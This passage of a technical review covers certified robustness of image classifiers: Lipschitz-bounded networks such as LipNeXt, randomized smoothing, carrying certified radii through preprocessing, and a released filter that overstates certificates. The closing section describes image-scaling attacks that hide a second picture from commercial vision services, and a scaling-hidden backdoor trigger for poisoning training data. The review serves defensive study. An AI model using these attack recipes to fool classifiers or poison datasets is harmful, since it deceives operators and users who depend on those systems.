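The choice of formula matters less than the variety of proposals suggests. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) compared seven types of dense layer on CIFAR-10 with everything else fixed. Certified accuracy at a radius of 0.14 ranged only from 75.4% to 78.1%.

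Activations can also reduce the margin. ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it sets negative values to zero, which brings different inputs closer together. Many Lipschitz networks instead use MinMax, which sorts values in pairs, or the absolute value. Both preserve the norm of the vector.

A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can be as accurate as one with a larger constant L, because dividing all the larger network's scores by L reduces its constant to 1 without changing its labels. Brau and colleagues also cite a proof that 1-Lipschitz residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input, can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. Nobody has proved the same for functions with several outputs. Lipschitz-bounded networks cannot use the attention layers of transformers, which multiply the input by itself and so have no upper limit on their rate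 of change. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at comparable radii.

A network with Lipschitz constant L = 1 still gives tiny radii unless training rewards large margins. To certify a radius ε, its margin must exceed √2·ε, which is 0.71 for a radius of 0.5. A common loss function subtracts that amount from the correct class's score before computing the loss. Another, GloRo, adds an artificial class whose score is the runner-up's plus √2·L·ε, so the image is certified at ε exactly when the top class still scores higher than the artificial one. BRONet's loss gives less weight to images whose margins already exceed the target, which leaves more capacity for the others.

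Even so, these networks struggle to fit their training data. Extra images from a diffusion model help. In *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, adding three generated images for each real CIFAR-10 image raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.14 from 69.2% to 78.1%. The paper attributes this to generated images being easier on average, so the network uses less of its limited capacity on odd examples near the decision boundary.

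### LipNeXt

Most Lipschitz networks have had at most 32 million parameters, and making them larger soon stopped helping. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reaches two billion parameters by changing how the orthogonal matrices are trained and removing convolutions.

The orthogonal matrices of a given size form a curved surface, or manifold, in the space of all matrices. An ordinary training step moves the weight matrix X in a straight line, which takes it off this surface. LipNeXt's optimizer first removes the part of the step that points off the surface. It uses the rest to compute a matrix Δ with Δᵀ = −Δ, then replaces X with X·exp(Δ). Since exp(Δ) is orthogonal, and the product of two orthogonal matrices is orthogonal, X stays orthogonal.

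An exact matrix exponential is slow to compute, but the steps are small, so a few terms of the series I + Δ + Δ²/2 + Δ³/6 + … are enough. If the Frobenius norm of Δ is below 0.05, the optimizer stops after Δ²/2, which leaves an error of at most about 0.00002. It adds one or two more terms for larger steps and computes the full exponential when the norm is 1 or more. The small errors add up, so after each pass through the training data the optimizer resets every matrix to the nearest orthogonal one. Without this reset, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.14 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%. Training uses 16-bit numbers, so the network's true Lipschitz constant also depends on rounding.

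The network also has to combine information from neighbouring positions. A convolution does this with weighted sums, which usually shrink some patterns. Averaging adjacent pixels, for example, wipes out alternating stripes. Hu and colleagues state a theorem that a single-channel convolution whose edges wrap around preserves all L2 distances only if it has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and, if the weight is −1, flips its sign.

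The reason is easiest to see for a single row of weights. To preserve all distances, the row must be perpendicular to every shifted copy of itself. If it had more than one nonzero weight, some shift would make only the first and last of them overlap, and their product would have to be zero, which is impossible. This argument requires the row to be short compared with the image, a condition that the published theorem omits. On an image row of three pixels, for example, the weights 2/3, 2/3 and −1/3 also preserve distances. The theorem holds for the small kernels that networks use.

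LipNeXt therefore uses shifts alone. At each position, a layer holds a list of values called channels. The spatial shift module moves a sixteenth of the channels one position up, another sixteenth down, and likewise left and right, while the other three quarters stay in place. One block of the network computes

σ(M Rᵀ S(R(X + p)) + b).

Here X is the block's input, S is the shift, and R and M are orthogonal matrices that mix channels. R makes each block shift a different combination of channels. The learned values p mark each position, because wrapping the edges around would otherwise hide where things are. Adding p or b moves all inputs equally and leaves the distances between them unchanged. Certified accuracy at radius 0.14 dropped to 53.6% with no shift and was 67.4% with every channel shifted.

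The activation σ is β-Abs, which takes the absolute value of a fraction β of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. With β = 0.5 and suitable rotations before and after, it reproduces MinMax, because max(a, b) = (a + b + |a − b|)/2. The researchers use β = 0.75, though the setting changes accuracy by less than a percentage point. After the last block, L2 pooling reduces each channel to the square root of its summed squares over all positions, which is the channel's L2 norm. By the triangle inequality, this norm changes by no more than the norm of the change to the channel, so the pooling also has Lipschitz constant 1.

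| CIFAR-10 network | Parameters | Accuracy without attack (%) | Certified at 0.14 | At 0.28 | At 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL (2022) | 136M | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| LiResNet | 83M | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
| BRONet | 68M | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64M | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256M | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| BRONet, generated images added | 68M | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
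| LipNeXt, generated images added | 512M | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

At nearly the same size, LipNeXt beat BRONet by 0.6 points of certified accuracy at the smallest radius and 3.4 at the largest. Training on generated images made a bigger difference, adding 7.7 points to BRONet at radius 0.14. Without generated images, the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt did worse than the smaller LipNeXt at 0.28 and 0.42, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small dataset. AOL, whose layers are only nearly orthogonal, had the best result at 0.42 among networks trained on real images, but its ordinary accuracy was about ten points lower.

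For ImageNet, they trained a separate network for each radius.

| ImageNet network | Parameters | Trained for 0.14: accuracy / certified (%) | Trained for 1.0: accuracy / certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51M | 45.6 / 35.0 | 18.8 / 14.2 |
| BRONet, generated images added | 86M | 52.3 / 40.7 | – |
| LipNeXt | 1B | 55.9 / 40.3 | 40.2 / 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2B | 57.0 / 41.2 | 41.0 / 22.4 |

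The gain at a radius of 1.0 is large, 8.2 points over LiResNet. At a radius of 0.14, the largest LipNeXt beats the best BRONet by only half a point with about 23 times as many parameters, although it was trained without generated images. Larger networks may well do better. On a subset of 400 classes, certified accuracy at 1.0 rose from 22.9% to 26.2% to 30.0% as the researchers doubled the number of channels twice, with no sign of levelling off. Increasing the depth from 32 blocks to 128 added only 0.6 points.

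### Lipschitz networks or smoothing?

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names Lipschitz networks and randomized smoothing as the current leaders for L2 changes. Lipschitz networks are much faster to run. In *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023) timed both methods on the same network and measured 0.004 seconds per image for the Lipschitz certificate and 0.9 seconds for smoothing with 10,000 samples. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) compared the two on networks that label every pixel and found that smoothing needed more than 1,000 samples to overtake the Lipschitz certificate, which made smoothing about 2,000 times slower per image.

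A Lipschitz certificate is also deterministic, so it never abstains, and its radius isn't limited by the number of votes. Hu and colleagues argue that even a 0.1% rate of wrong certificates makes smoothing unsuitable for security-critical uses, and that a lower rate would take many more samples. However, when votes are unanimous, the number needed for a given radius grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, so going from one failure in a thousand to one in a billion triples it.

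Smoothing's advantage is accuracy, especially on large photographs.

| Certified accuracy (%) | Lipschitz network | Smoothing, 2019 | Smoothing with a diffusion model, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, radius 0.25 | 69.5 | 61.0 | 79.3 |
| CIFAR-10, radius 0.5 | 52.2 | 43.0 | 65.5 |
| CIFAR-10, radius 0.75 | 41.7 | 32.0 | 48.7 |
| CIFAR-10, radius 1.0 | 35.1 | 22.0 | 35.5 |
| ImageNet, radius 1.0 | 22.4 | 37 | 54.3 |

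The CIFAR-10 rows come from *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, and the Lipschitz figure for ImageNet comes from LipNeXt. On CIFAR-10, the 2023 Lipschitz network beats the original smoothing method at every radius and comes close to the diffusion method at 1.0. Hedayatnia and colleagues have since improved on the diffusion method. LipNeXt's published results stop at a radius of 0.42, so they don't show how the methods compare at larger radii.

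On ImageNet, smoothing performs much better. The two-billion-parameter LipNeXt certifies fewer images at a radius of 1.0 than the smoothed networks of 2019. The diffusion method certifies 71.1% at a radius of 0.5, while LipNeXt certifies 41.2% at 0.14. Part of the gap probably comes from training, since smoothing can reuse any large pretrained classifier, including transformers, and a Lipschitz network needs its own architecture and training run. Hu and colleagues leave training on large collections of captioned images to future work. For now, an operator who needs useful radii on full-size photographs has to use smoothing and classify many noisy copies of each image.

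### Using both at once

Randomized smoothing relies on the same inequality as Lipschitz-bounded networks, but its limit on how fast the scores can change comes from the added noise instead of the network's weights. In the shorter proof of the smoothing radius, Φ⁻¹ of each vote share is a score with Lipschitz constant 1/σ, so that radius is also a margin divided by 2/σ. The divisor has a 2 where the formula for Lipschitz networks has √2 because the 1/σ limit applies to each score separately, so one score could fall at the maximum rate while the other rises at the same rate.

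Smoothing also enlarges the certified radius of a network whose Lipschitz constant is already known. Delattre, Araujo and colleagues consider a network whose class probabilities each have constant L. Smoothing alone guarantees a constant of 1/(σ√(2π)) for each averaged probability, whatever the network. They combine the two constants to prove a bound of L·erf(1/(2√2·Lσ)), where the error function erf rises from 0 towards 1. This bound is smaller than both L and 1/(σ√(2π)). The gain is greatest when those two are equal, where the combined constant is 21% lower and the radius about 26% larger.

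They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a network whose Lipschitz constant was 5. At a radius of 0.25, the Lipschitz bound alone certified 27.2% of images, smoothing alone 28.2% and the combination 39.1%. All three used the simple margin formula, which gives smoothing a smaller radius than the Φ⁻¹ formula when the vote is nearly unanimous, so smoothing alone can probably do better than this test shows. In their 2025 paper, Delattre, Caillon and colleagues put a Lipschitz constant into the Φ⁻¹ formula and got larger radii. But they estimated that constant by searching near each image, and they present the results as approximations, not guarantees.

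Other designs combine a Lipschitz bound with random noise in one network. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) joins a backbone with a Lipschitz constant of at most 2 to branches that use random noise. *SPLITZ* (Zhong and Tandon, 2024) limits the constant of the first few layers and adds the noise after them. If the first layers shrink distances by at least half, and the smoothed part has a certified radius of 0.8 at its own input, the whole network has a certified radius of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 at the image. The same calculation works for a preprocessing step placed in front of a certified classifier.

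SPLITZ uses a local Lipschitz constant, which holds only within some distance γ of the image, so the certified radius can't exceed γ. A larger γ raises that limit but may include regions where the network's output changes faster, which would reduce the radius, so the program searches for the γ that gives the largest radius. SPLITZ certified 43.2% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 1.0, compared with 35.5% for the diffusion method in 2022. On ImageNet, it certified 38.6% at a radius of 1.5 and 23.9% at 3.0, compared with 38.1% and 13.1% for the diffusion method.

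## Carrying a radius back through a preprocessing step

A certified radius applies at one point on the path from upload to label. In randomized smoothing, that point is where the software adds the noise, and in a Lipschitz-bounded network it is the network's input. Steps after that point need no further argument. If a step before it has a Lipschitz constant, dividing the radius by that constant gives the radius before the step. Some systems also throw away part of the noisy copies, and then the usual formula can give a wrong radius.

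### Noise first, then a fixed step

Let T be any preprocessing step, such as standardizing, resizing or compressing. Suppose the system adds noise ε to the image x, applies T to every noisy copy and then runs the network f. The smoothed classifier returns the class c that maximizes P(f(T(x + ε)) = c). T followed by f is itself a base classifier, and the smoothing theorem holds for every base classifier, so the usual radius applies to x, the image before T.

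The radius holds however T behaves, because the vote shares already include T's effect on the noisy copies. For example, it holds even if T turns every value below 0.5 black and every other value white, so that two images that differ by 0.0002 in a single value can come out a full unit apart. But T can make the radius smaller. If it destroys detail that the network needs, fewer copies get the top label and p_A falls.

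The step must be the same for every image in the ball. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, prove that T may use random numbers of its own as long as their distribution does not depend on the image. The proof no longer applies if the software takes T's settings from the clean upload. For example, a program might measure the upload's brightness once, calculate a correction and apply it to all the noisy copies. An attacker who alters the upload also alters the correction, so F is a different function after the attack. Measuring the brightness of each noisy copy separately restores the guarantee.

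The drawback is the amount of computation. To certify the 4,000 × 3,000 phone picture itself, the system has to add noise to all 36 million values in each copy, then shrink and crop it. With 100,000 copies, one photograph requires 3.6 trillion random numbers and 100,000 resizing operations. The network also needs training on pictures that have had noise added and then been shrunk and cropped in the same way.

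For some steps, the system can get the same radius with less computation. One is averaging blocks of pixels, which lets larger images tolerate more noise. Cohen and colleagues prove that with 2 × 2 blocks, adding noise of strength 2σ before the averaging gives the same votes as adding noise of strength σ after it, but twice the radius. An operator can therefore average first, add the weaker noise to the small image and double the resulting radius.

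### Step first, then the certified classifier

When T runs before the noise, or before a Lipschitz-bounded network, the certified radius R applies to T(x). Let L be a Lipschitz constant of T, so that

‖T(x + δ) − T(x)‖ ≤ L‖δ‖.

If ‖δ‖ < R/L, then L‖δ‖ < R, so T(x + δ) lies inside the certified ball around T(x) and the label stays the same. The radius before T is therefore at least R/L. Averaging 2 × 2 squares has L = 1/2, which again doubles the radius. When several steps are applied in a row, their constants multiply.

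In standardization, subtracting the channel averages does not change distances, but dividing by the standard deviations does. For ImageNet the smallest of the three standard deviations is 0.224, so L = 1/0.224, or about 4.46, and a radius of 1 after standardization is a radius of 0.224 before it. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 votes, smoothing cannot certify a radius above 1.91. If the software adds that noise after standardizing, the noise shrinks by the same factor, and the limit is 0.43 in ordinary pixel units.

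This conversion loses little because the three standard deviations are nearly equal. The certificate covers an ellipsoid of changes that reaches 0.229 in the red channel, 0.224 in green and 0.225 in blue, and a ball of radius 0.224 almost fills it. Cropping only drops values, so it cannot lengthen a change. L is therefore 1, and the radius carries over unchanged. The same radius applies to changes in the discarded border, even though they cannot affect the label. R/L is the radius of the largest ball that the argument can guarantee, and the true safe region may extend far beyond that ball in some directions.

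The argument gives a radius only if L is finite. The black-and-white step above has no finite L, because it can turn a change of 0.0002, or any smaller change, into a change of 1. JPEG compression has no finite L either, because it rounds. A certificate computed after such a step, however large, therefore does not imply one before it, though this does not prove that the system is fragile. If the operator adds the noise before the step instead, the theorem applies again.

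As in SPLITZ, a constant that holds only within a distance γ of the image is enough, but the radius then cannot exceed γ.

### Which image the ImageNet radii describe

Cohen and colleagues' published code preprocesses images both before and after adding noise. The data loader decodes a photograph, shrinks it, crops it to 224 × 224 and scales the values to between 0 and 1. The certification routine then makes copies of that array and adds Gaussian noise to each. The base classifier runs on the noisy copies, and its first layer standardizes them.

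The published ImageNet radii therefore apply to the cropped 224 × 224 image, in ordinary pixel units. Because cropping has L = 1, a radius of 0.5 for the crop also holds for the resized image before cropping. It does not automatically carry over to the original photograph, because the constant for resizing depends on the method the software uses. The CIFAR-10 radii apply directly to the dataset's test images, which are already 32 × 32.

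An engineer who reuses this code can easily get the order wrong, because many data loaders standardize by default. If one of them feeds the certification routine, the program raises no error and prints radii about 4.5 times too large in pixel units. The training noise would be weaker by the same factor, so certified accuracy at each printed radius would look unusually high.

### An encoder as the preprocessing step

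Large systems often split a classifier into two parts. A general-purpose network, the encoder, turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and a small classifier assigns a label to the features. The encoder is then a preprocessing step for the small classifier, but its Lipschitz constant is hard to bound tightly.

*REaaS* (Qu, Jia and Gong, 2023) studies a cloud company that runs the encoder for clients who train their own small classifiers. Clients cannot inspect the encoder's weights. To certify the whole system by smoothing the image, a client has to send every noisy copy to the cloud, which takes 100,000 queries per image. REaaS uses two queries instead. In the first, the client requests the features of the clean image. It then certifies its classifier around those features by any method, which gives a radius R_F in feature space. In the second query, the client sends the image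 and R_F, and the server returns a radius R for the image.

The server looks for the largest r such that no change to the image shorter than r can move the features by R_F or more. It proceeds by binary search:

1. Start with the range from 0 to 10 and try the midpoint r.
2. For each feature, use CROWN, a method that encloses a network's output between two linear functions, to bound how far the feature can fall or rise when the image changes by at most r.
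3. Square the larger of the two movements for each feature, add the squares and take the root. This is an upper bound on how far the whole feature vector can move.
4. If the bound is below R_F, continue in the upper half of the range, otherwise in the lower half.
5. Stop when the range is narrower than 0.001 and return its lower end.

With these settings the search takes 14 rounds. The result is safe because the server only returns a value that passed the test. It is also conservative, since the third step assumes that one change to the image could push every feature to its extreme at once.

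Qu and colleagues measured the average certified radius over all test images, counting misclassified ones as zero. They trained two encoders on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, and small classifiers on three other datasets, with every image at 32 × 32. They trained one encoder normally and the other with a penalty on the product of its layers' spectral norms, which is an upper bound on the encoder's Lipschitz constant.

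| Average certified radius | Ordinary encoder, noise on the image | Ordinary encoder, noise on the features | Penalized encoder, noise on the features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.157 | 0.020 | 0.171 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.226 | 0.011 | 0.275 |
| STL-10 | 0.134 | 0.015 | 0.143 |

The first two columns use the same kind of encoder, and the only real difference is whether the noise is added to the image or to the features. Noise on the image gives radii 8 to 20 times larger, because the proof then needs no information about the encoder. With noise on the features, the radius must be reduced to account for how much the encoder can amplify changes to the image, and for an ordinary encoder this removes almost the entire radius. Adversarial training of the encoder hardly helped, giving a radius of 0.024 on CIFAR-10. That encoder may well resist attacks better than the ordinary one,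 but the search can only use stability that CROWN can prove.

With the penalty, REaaS does slightly better than smoothing the image, and the server takes about 1 second per test image instead of 73. The comparison is a little unfair to smoothing, which had to use the ordinary encoder. The experiment also used small networks and small images. The computation CROWN needs grows with the cube of the layer width, so the experiment does not establish that the search would work for a modern encoder on full-size photographs.

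Another of their tests illustrates the R/L rule. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 64 × 64, had the server shrink them back to 32 × 32, and treated the resizing as an extra linear layer. With smoothing at a fixed σ, the average radius almost exactly doubled, from 0.153 to 0.305. The radius grew because the same change in the features corresponded to a larger change in the enlarged image, not because the classifier had improved.

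### Orthogonal encoders

Even if the penalty helps by keeping L small, a linear orthogonal encoder gains nothing over ordinary smoothing. Such an encoder has L = 1, so a radius in feature space carries back to the image undiminished, but it is the same radius that ordinary smoothing gives. Let the encoder be a matrix Q with QQᵀ = I. If ε is image noise of strength σ, then Qε has covariance σ²QQᵀ = σ²I. Adding noise of strength σ to the features Qx therefore produces the same distribution as adding it to the image and then applying Q, so the votes and the radius are the same.

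Real orthogonal networks have activations between the linear layers, so the two are no longer identical, but the published results are close to what the linear case predicts. In Zhong and Tandon's comparison, smoothing combined with an orthogonal network certified 45.9% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.5 and 19.2% at 1.0, compared with 43.0% and 22.0% for plain smoothing. On ImageNet, at a radius of 1.5, the combination certified 28.4% of images and plain smoothing certified 29.0%.

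SPLITZ reached 43.2% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 1.0 with first layers that shrink distances. These layers have to shrink the differences that do not matter for the label more than those that do, and presumably the training achieves some of this. Halving all distances equally would not help, because although R/L would double for a given R, the classes would also lie half as far apart and the same noise would confuse them more.

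### When the system discards noisy copies

So far, every noisy copy has counted toward the vote. Some systems drop copies on which the network has low confidence or some other check fails, and count labels only among the rest. The remaining votes tend to be more unanimous, so the usual formula gives a larger radius, but that radius can be false.

Let s_c(x) be the probability that a noisy copy of x survives and gets label c, and let ζ(x) be the probability that it survives. The share of survivors with label c is p_c(x) = s_c(x)/ζ(x). The proof of the smoothing theorem compares the probabilities that noisy copies of two images fall in the same fixed set. The images that survive and get label c form such a set, so the proof limits how fast s_c can change as x changes. It does not limit p_c in this way, because the denominator ζ also changes.

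Khilji and colleagues give an example in which the image is a single number and the noise has σ = 1. The network has two classes and is more than 90% confident in class 0 below −1 and in class 1 above 1. The system discards noisy copies that land in between. For an image at −0.1, a copy lands below −1 with probability Φ(−0.9) = 0.184 and above 1 with probability Φ(−1.1) = 0.136. The system therefore discards 68% of the copies, and class 0 gets 0.184/0.320, or 57.6%, of the remaining votes. The usual formula gives a radius of Φ⁻¹(0.576) = 0.19. But the setup is symmetric about zero, so the label changes there, only 0.1 away, and an image at 0.01 gets class 1 despite being well inside the radius.

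The error can be arbitrarily large. If the two thresholds are moved out to −5 and 5, an image only about 0.21 from zero gives class 0 some 90% of the surviving votes, for which the usual formula gives a radius of 1.28. This happens because fewer than one copy in a million survives, and in the far tails of a Gaussian a small shift drastically changes the balance between the two sides. Khilji and colleagues prove more generally that for any share between 50% and 100% and any distance, however short, some filter gives the top label that share of the surviving votes while the label changes within that distance, so the shares among survivors alone cannot guarantee any radius.

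### Why convex filters are safe

Khilji and colleagues show that the usual formula still gives a valid radius after filtering if the noisy images that the system keeps form a fixed convex set, meaning a set that contains the line segment between any two of its points. In that case, the vote shares among the kept images obey the same limits as ordinary vote shares.

The reason is the spread of the surviving copies. When the centre of the noise moves by a small amount, their average moves by that amount times their variance divided by σ². Restricting a Gaussian to a convex set never increases its variance in any direction, so the average of the surviving copies moves no further than that of the full noise. Keeping only two separate tails does increase the variance. In the example with thresholds at −1 and 1, the copies that survive when the noise is centred at zero have a variance of about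 2.5, compared with 1 for the full noise. The full proof needs more than this variance argument and uses a known theorem about densities that fall off at least as fast as a Gaussian, which include any Gaussian restricted to a convex set.

A rule that keeps noisy copies whose average brightness lies in a fixed range accepts a convex set of images. A rule that keeps only copies with every value between 0 and 1 does too, though at the usual noise levels almost no noisy photograph would pass it. There is no reason to expect the images on which a neural network is confident to form a convex set.

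A filter between these extremes may be non-convex but still leave the survivors no wider than the original noise. Khilji and colleagues built one that keeps two parallel bands on either side of a plane, close enough together that the spread across them cannot exceed σ. The usual formula can fail for such a filter, but a weaker one derived from Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, is valid for the survivors' shares. On 2,000 images from CIFAR-10.2, a newer test set with the CIFAR-10 classes, this method certified 892 correctly at a radius of 0.2, compared with 948 for the same network without a filter.

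### Counting the discarded copies

For an arbitrary filter, the remedy is to leave the discarded copies in the denominator. Let L_A be a lower confidence bound on s_A, the probability that a copy survives and gets the winning label, and let U_B be an upper bound on the same probability for every rival. Then the label is constant within

r = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(L_A) − Φ⁻¹(U_B)].

The usual proof applies to the sets "survives and gets A" and "survives and gets B". Within radius r, the probability of surviving and getting A stays above the corresponding probability for every other class. Dividing all these probabilities by the same ζ does not change their order, so A also wins the filtered vote. The classifier and its labels do not change, and the calculation needs no extra runs of the network. In effect, "discarded" becomes one more output of the base classifier, so the filter is again a fixed step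 after the noise.

Suppose σ = 0.5, the system discards nine copies in ten, and the survivors split 90 to 10 between two labels. Applied to those shares, the usual formula gives a radius of 0.64. The joint probabilities of surviving and receiving each label are 0.09 and 0.01, which give a radius of 0.25. For two labels, no formula can certify a larger radius from these two probabilities alone, because for some filter and classifier with these probabilities, the nearest label change is exactly that far away.

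The simpler radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A), which needs only the winner's share, counts every discarded copy as a vote for one rival, so it certifies nothing when a strict filter leaves the winner with less than half of all copies. Khilji and colleagues instead bound the strongest rival's share in two ways and use the smaller bound. The first is an upper bound computed from each rival's own surviving votes. The second is 1 minus a lower bound on the probability that a copy either gets the winning label or is discarded, which limits the combined share of all rivals. Because this method needs extra confidence bounds, they split the permitted failure probability into three parts. Their procedure fixes the total number of copies in advance. A program that draws copies until enough survive needs different statistics and a record of how many it rejected, because the certificate depends on that number.

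### A released filter that certifies too much

This mistake appears in published code. AuditVotes, a 2026 method by Lai and colleagues mainly for certifying networks on graphs, also has a version for images. It keeps a noisy copy only if the network's top confidence exceeds 0.9, divides the vote count by the number of copies kept, and puts the result into the usual formula. Khilji and colleagues reran the released CIFAR-10 network with σ = 0.25 and 10,000 copies per image on the CIFAR-10 test set and on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of 2,021 images. On average, the filter kept 49% of the copies on CIFAR-10 and 35% on CIFAR-10.1.

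| Correct with a radius above 0.5 (%) | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter, usual formula (not a valid certificate) | 60.1 | 44.1 |
| Filter, discarded copies counted | 32.0 | 17.5 |
| No filter | 39.2 | 24.0 |

With a valid calculation, the filter lowers certified accuracy by about 7 points. An invalid calculation had made it seem to add about 20. Of the nine confidence thresholds the researchers tried on the same network, the best was zero, which discards nothing.

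A result can be true even if its proof is invalid, so they also looked for actual label changes. They picked 128 images from CIFAR-10.1 by a rule that didn't depend on the network's output, and 107 of these had a positive radius under the released calculation. A gradient-based search found candidate changes for twelve. Tests with 250,000 fresh noisy copies of each original and each changed image confirmed that the filtered vote gave a different label within the radius from the usual formula in all twelve cases. In one case, a picture labelled "cat" became "bird" after a change of 0.32, although the formula gave a radius of at least 0.37. These twelve came from a single search, so other images in the group may fail too.

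The researchers also tested images that they chose because they expected trouble. Out of a million noisy copies of one picture, 52,295 were kept and labeled "horse", and 965 were kept and labeled "dog". From these counts, the usual formula gave a radius of at least 0.51. But a change of 0.46, which is within that radius, left "horse" with 7,182 votes and "dog" with 17,611. When the discarded copies are counted, the original votes support a radius of only about 0.18.

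## Resizing and image-scaling attacks

Most photographs must shrink before classification, so the operator needs to know how much shrinking can increase the norm of a perturbation. The maximum factor is the Lipschitz constant of the resize. The usual methods compute each new pixel as a weighted sum of old ones, so the resize is a linear map and its constant is easy to calculate from the weights. The same constant limits how well an attacker can hide a second picture in a photograph so that it appears only after resizing.

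### The spectral norm of a resize

If x is a vector of the image's values, resizing multiplies x by a matrix W, with one row for each value of the new image, and turns a change δ into Wδ. The Lipschitz constant is the spectral norm ‖W‖, so by the R/L rule a radius R after the resize becomes R/‖W‖ before it. The image libraries examined in *Seeing is Not Believing* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) resize in two passes, first horizontally and then vertically. Each pass has its own small matrix, and ‖W‖ is the product of the two matrices' spectral norms.

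The crudest way to shrink an image by a factor of k is to keep one pixel from each k × k block. Wδ is then δ with most of its entries deleted. Deleting entries never increases a vector's norm, and a perturbation confined to the kept pixels keeps the same norm, so ‖W‖ = 1 and the radius stays R.

Averaging each block increases the radius to kR. Each row of W then has k² nonzero weights of 1/k², so its length is √(k² · 1/k⁴) = 1/k. No two rows use the same pixel, so the rows are perpendicular, WWᵀ = I/k² and ‖W‖ = 1/k. The most damaging change shifts all the pixels in a block by the same amount. Averaging removes any change that sums to zero within every block.

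Enlarging an image, by contrast, reduces the certified radius. If the software copies each pixel into a k × k block, every squared difference occurs k² times, so the ℓ2 norm of any change grows by a factor of k and the radius drops from R to R/k. For a smoothed classifier, this loss is mostly offset because a larger image tolerates more noise and can have a larger radius to begin with.

Bilinear interpolation, a common default, mixes the four pixels nearest to each sampling point. When k is even, the point lies where four pixels meet, so each gets a weight of 1/4 and ‖W‖ is 1/2 however large k is. When k is odd, the point falls on the centre of a pixel, so the method keeps one pixel per block.

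| Resizing by a whole factor k | Spectral norm | Radius before resizing |
|---|---|---|
| Keep one pixel per block | 1 | R |
| Bilinear with four pixels, k odd | 1 | R |
| Bilinear with four pixels, k even | 1/2 | 2R |
| Average each block | 1/k | kR |
| Enlarge by repeating pixels | k | R/k |

Any shrinking method that leaves a plain grey picture plain grey has a norm of at least 1/k. If all N values of an image change by c, the change has length c√N. After shrinking, N/k² values still differ by c, so the length is c√N/k. Block averaging reaches this minimum norm, so it gives the largest radius an ordinary resize allows. The same effect explains the doubling that Qu and colleagues measured when they treated resizing as a linear layer.

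For the phone picture that shrinks from 4,000 × 3,000 to 341 × 256 pixels, k is about 11.7. A radius of 0.5 at the model input becomes 5.9 on the original picture with averaging and stays 0.5 with pixel skipping. Spread evenly over the original's 36 million values, a radius of 5.9 still allows a change of only 0.001 each, a quarter of one level on the 0–255 scale.

The radius R/‖W‖ applies only between uploads with the same dimensions, because a different size means a different W. Covering a range of scale factors takes a different kind of certificate. The resized values must also stay unrounded. Rounding them to whole levels can increase the difference between two resized images by up to one level per value, or 1.52 in L2 at 224 × 224, which is more than many certified radii. An operator who relies on R/‖W‖ should therefore resize in floating point.

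### A picture inside a picture

Xiao and colleagues made a photograph of a sheep that turned into a wolf when an image library shrank it. Such an attack starts from two pictures, a full-size one, s, for people to see, and a small one, t, for the classifier to receive. The attacker looks for the smallest change Δ that makes the resized photograph match t:

minimize ‖Δ‖² subject to ‖W(s + Δ) − t‖∞ ≤ ε,

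with every value of s + Δ between 0 and 1. Standard quadratic programming solves this. The problem does not involve the classifier at all, only the resizing method and the target size, and services draw both from a short list of common choices. On four commercial image-recognition services, Xiao and colleagues could test all the likely combinations with 150 pictures.

They then hid the same sheep in 935 photographs of other things. The services of Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent ranked "sheep" or "goat" first for every photograph. Microsoft's Azure returned several kinds of description, including tags, and gave the tag "sheep" a confidence above 0.9 for more than 60% of the photographs.

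Image-scaling attacks work because many resizing methods ignore most of the photograph. *Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020) explains this through signal processing. A resizing method computes a weighted average of the pixels in a small window around each sampling point. If the window is w pixels wide and the points are k pixels apart, the method reads at most (w/k)² of the pixels. For the phone picture, that is 0.7% for a method that copies single pixels and 2.9% for bilinear interpolation with a window of two. An attacker who controls those pixels controls the small picture and can leave the other 97% or more unchanged. When the same effect happens by accident, engineers call it aliasing, which causes the false patterns that appear in a picture of a striped shirt.

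A second picture is easier to hide in a larger upload. Quiring and colleagues showed attack images to 36 people and asked what they could see. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, participants missed most hidden pictures once the original was more than five times as wide and high as the resized image. They always spotted the second picture with Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods, whose windows widen as the scaling ratio k grows.

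An attacker can also use image scaling to tamper with training data. Quiring and Rieck (2020), in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, put a black square into some training images so that a network would learn to link the square with a chosen label. With 5% of the training data altered, the network gave that label to nearly every test image containing the square. Hiding the square with a scaling attack, so that it appeared only after the image was shrunk, did not lower the success rate. A person checking the full-size training images would see at most some odd noise in one corner.

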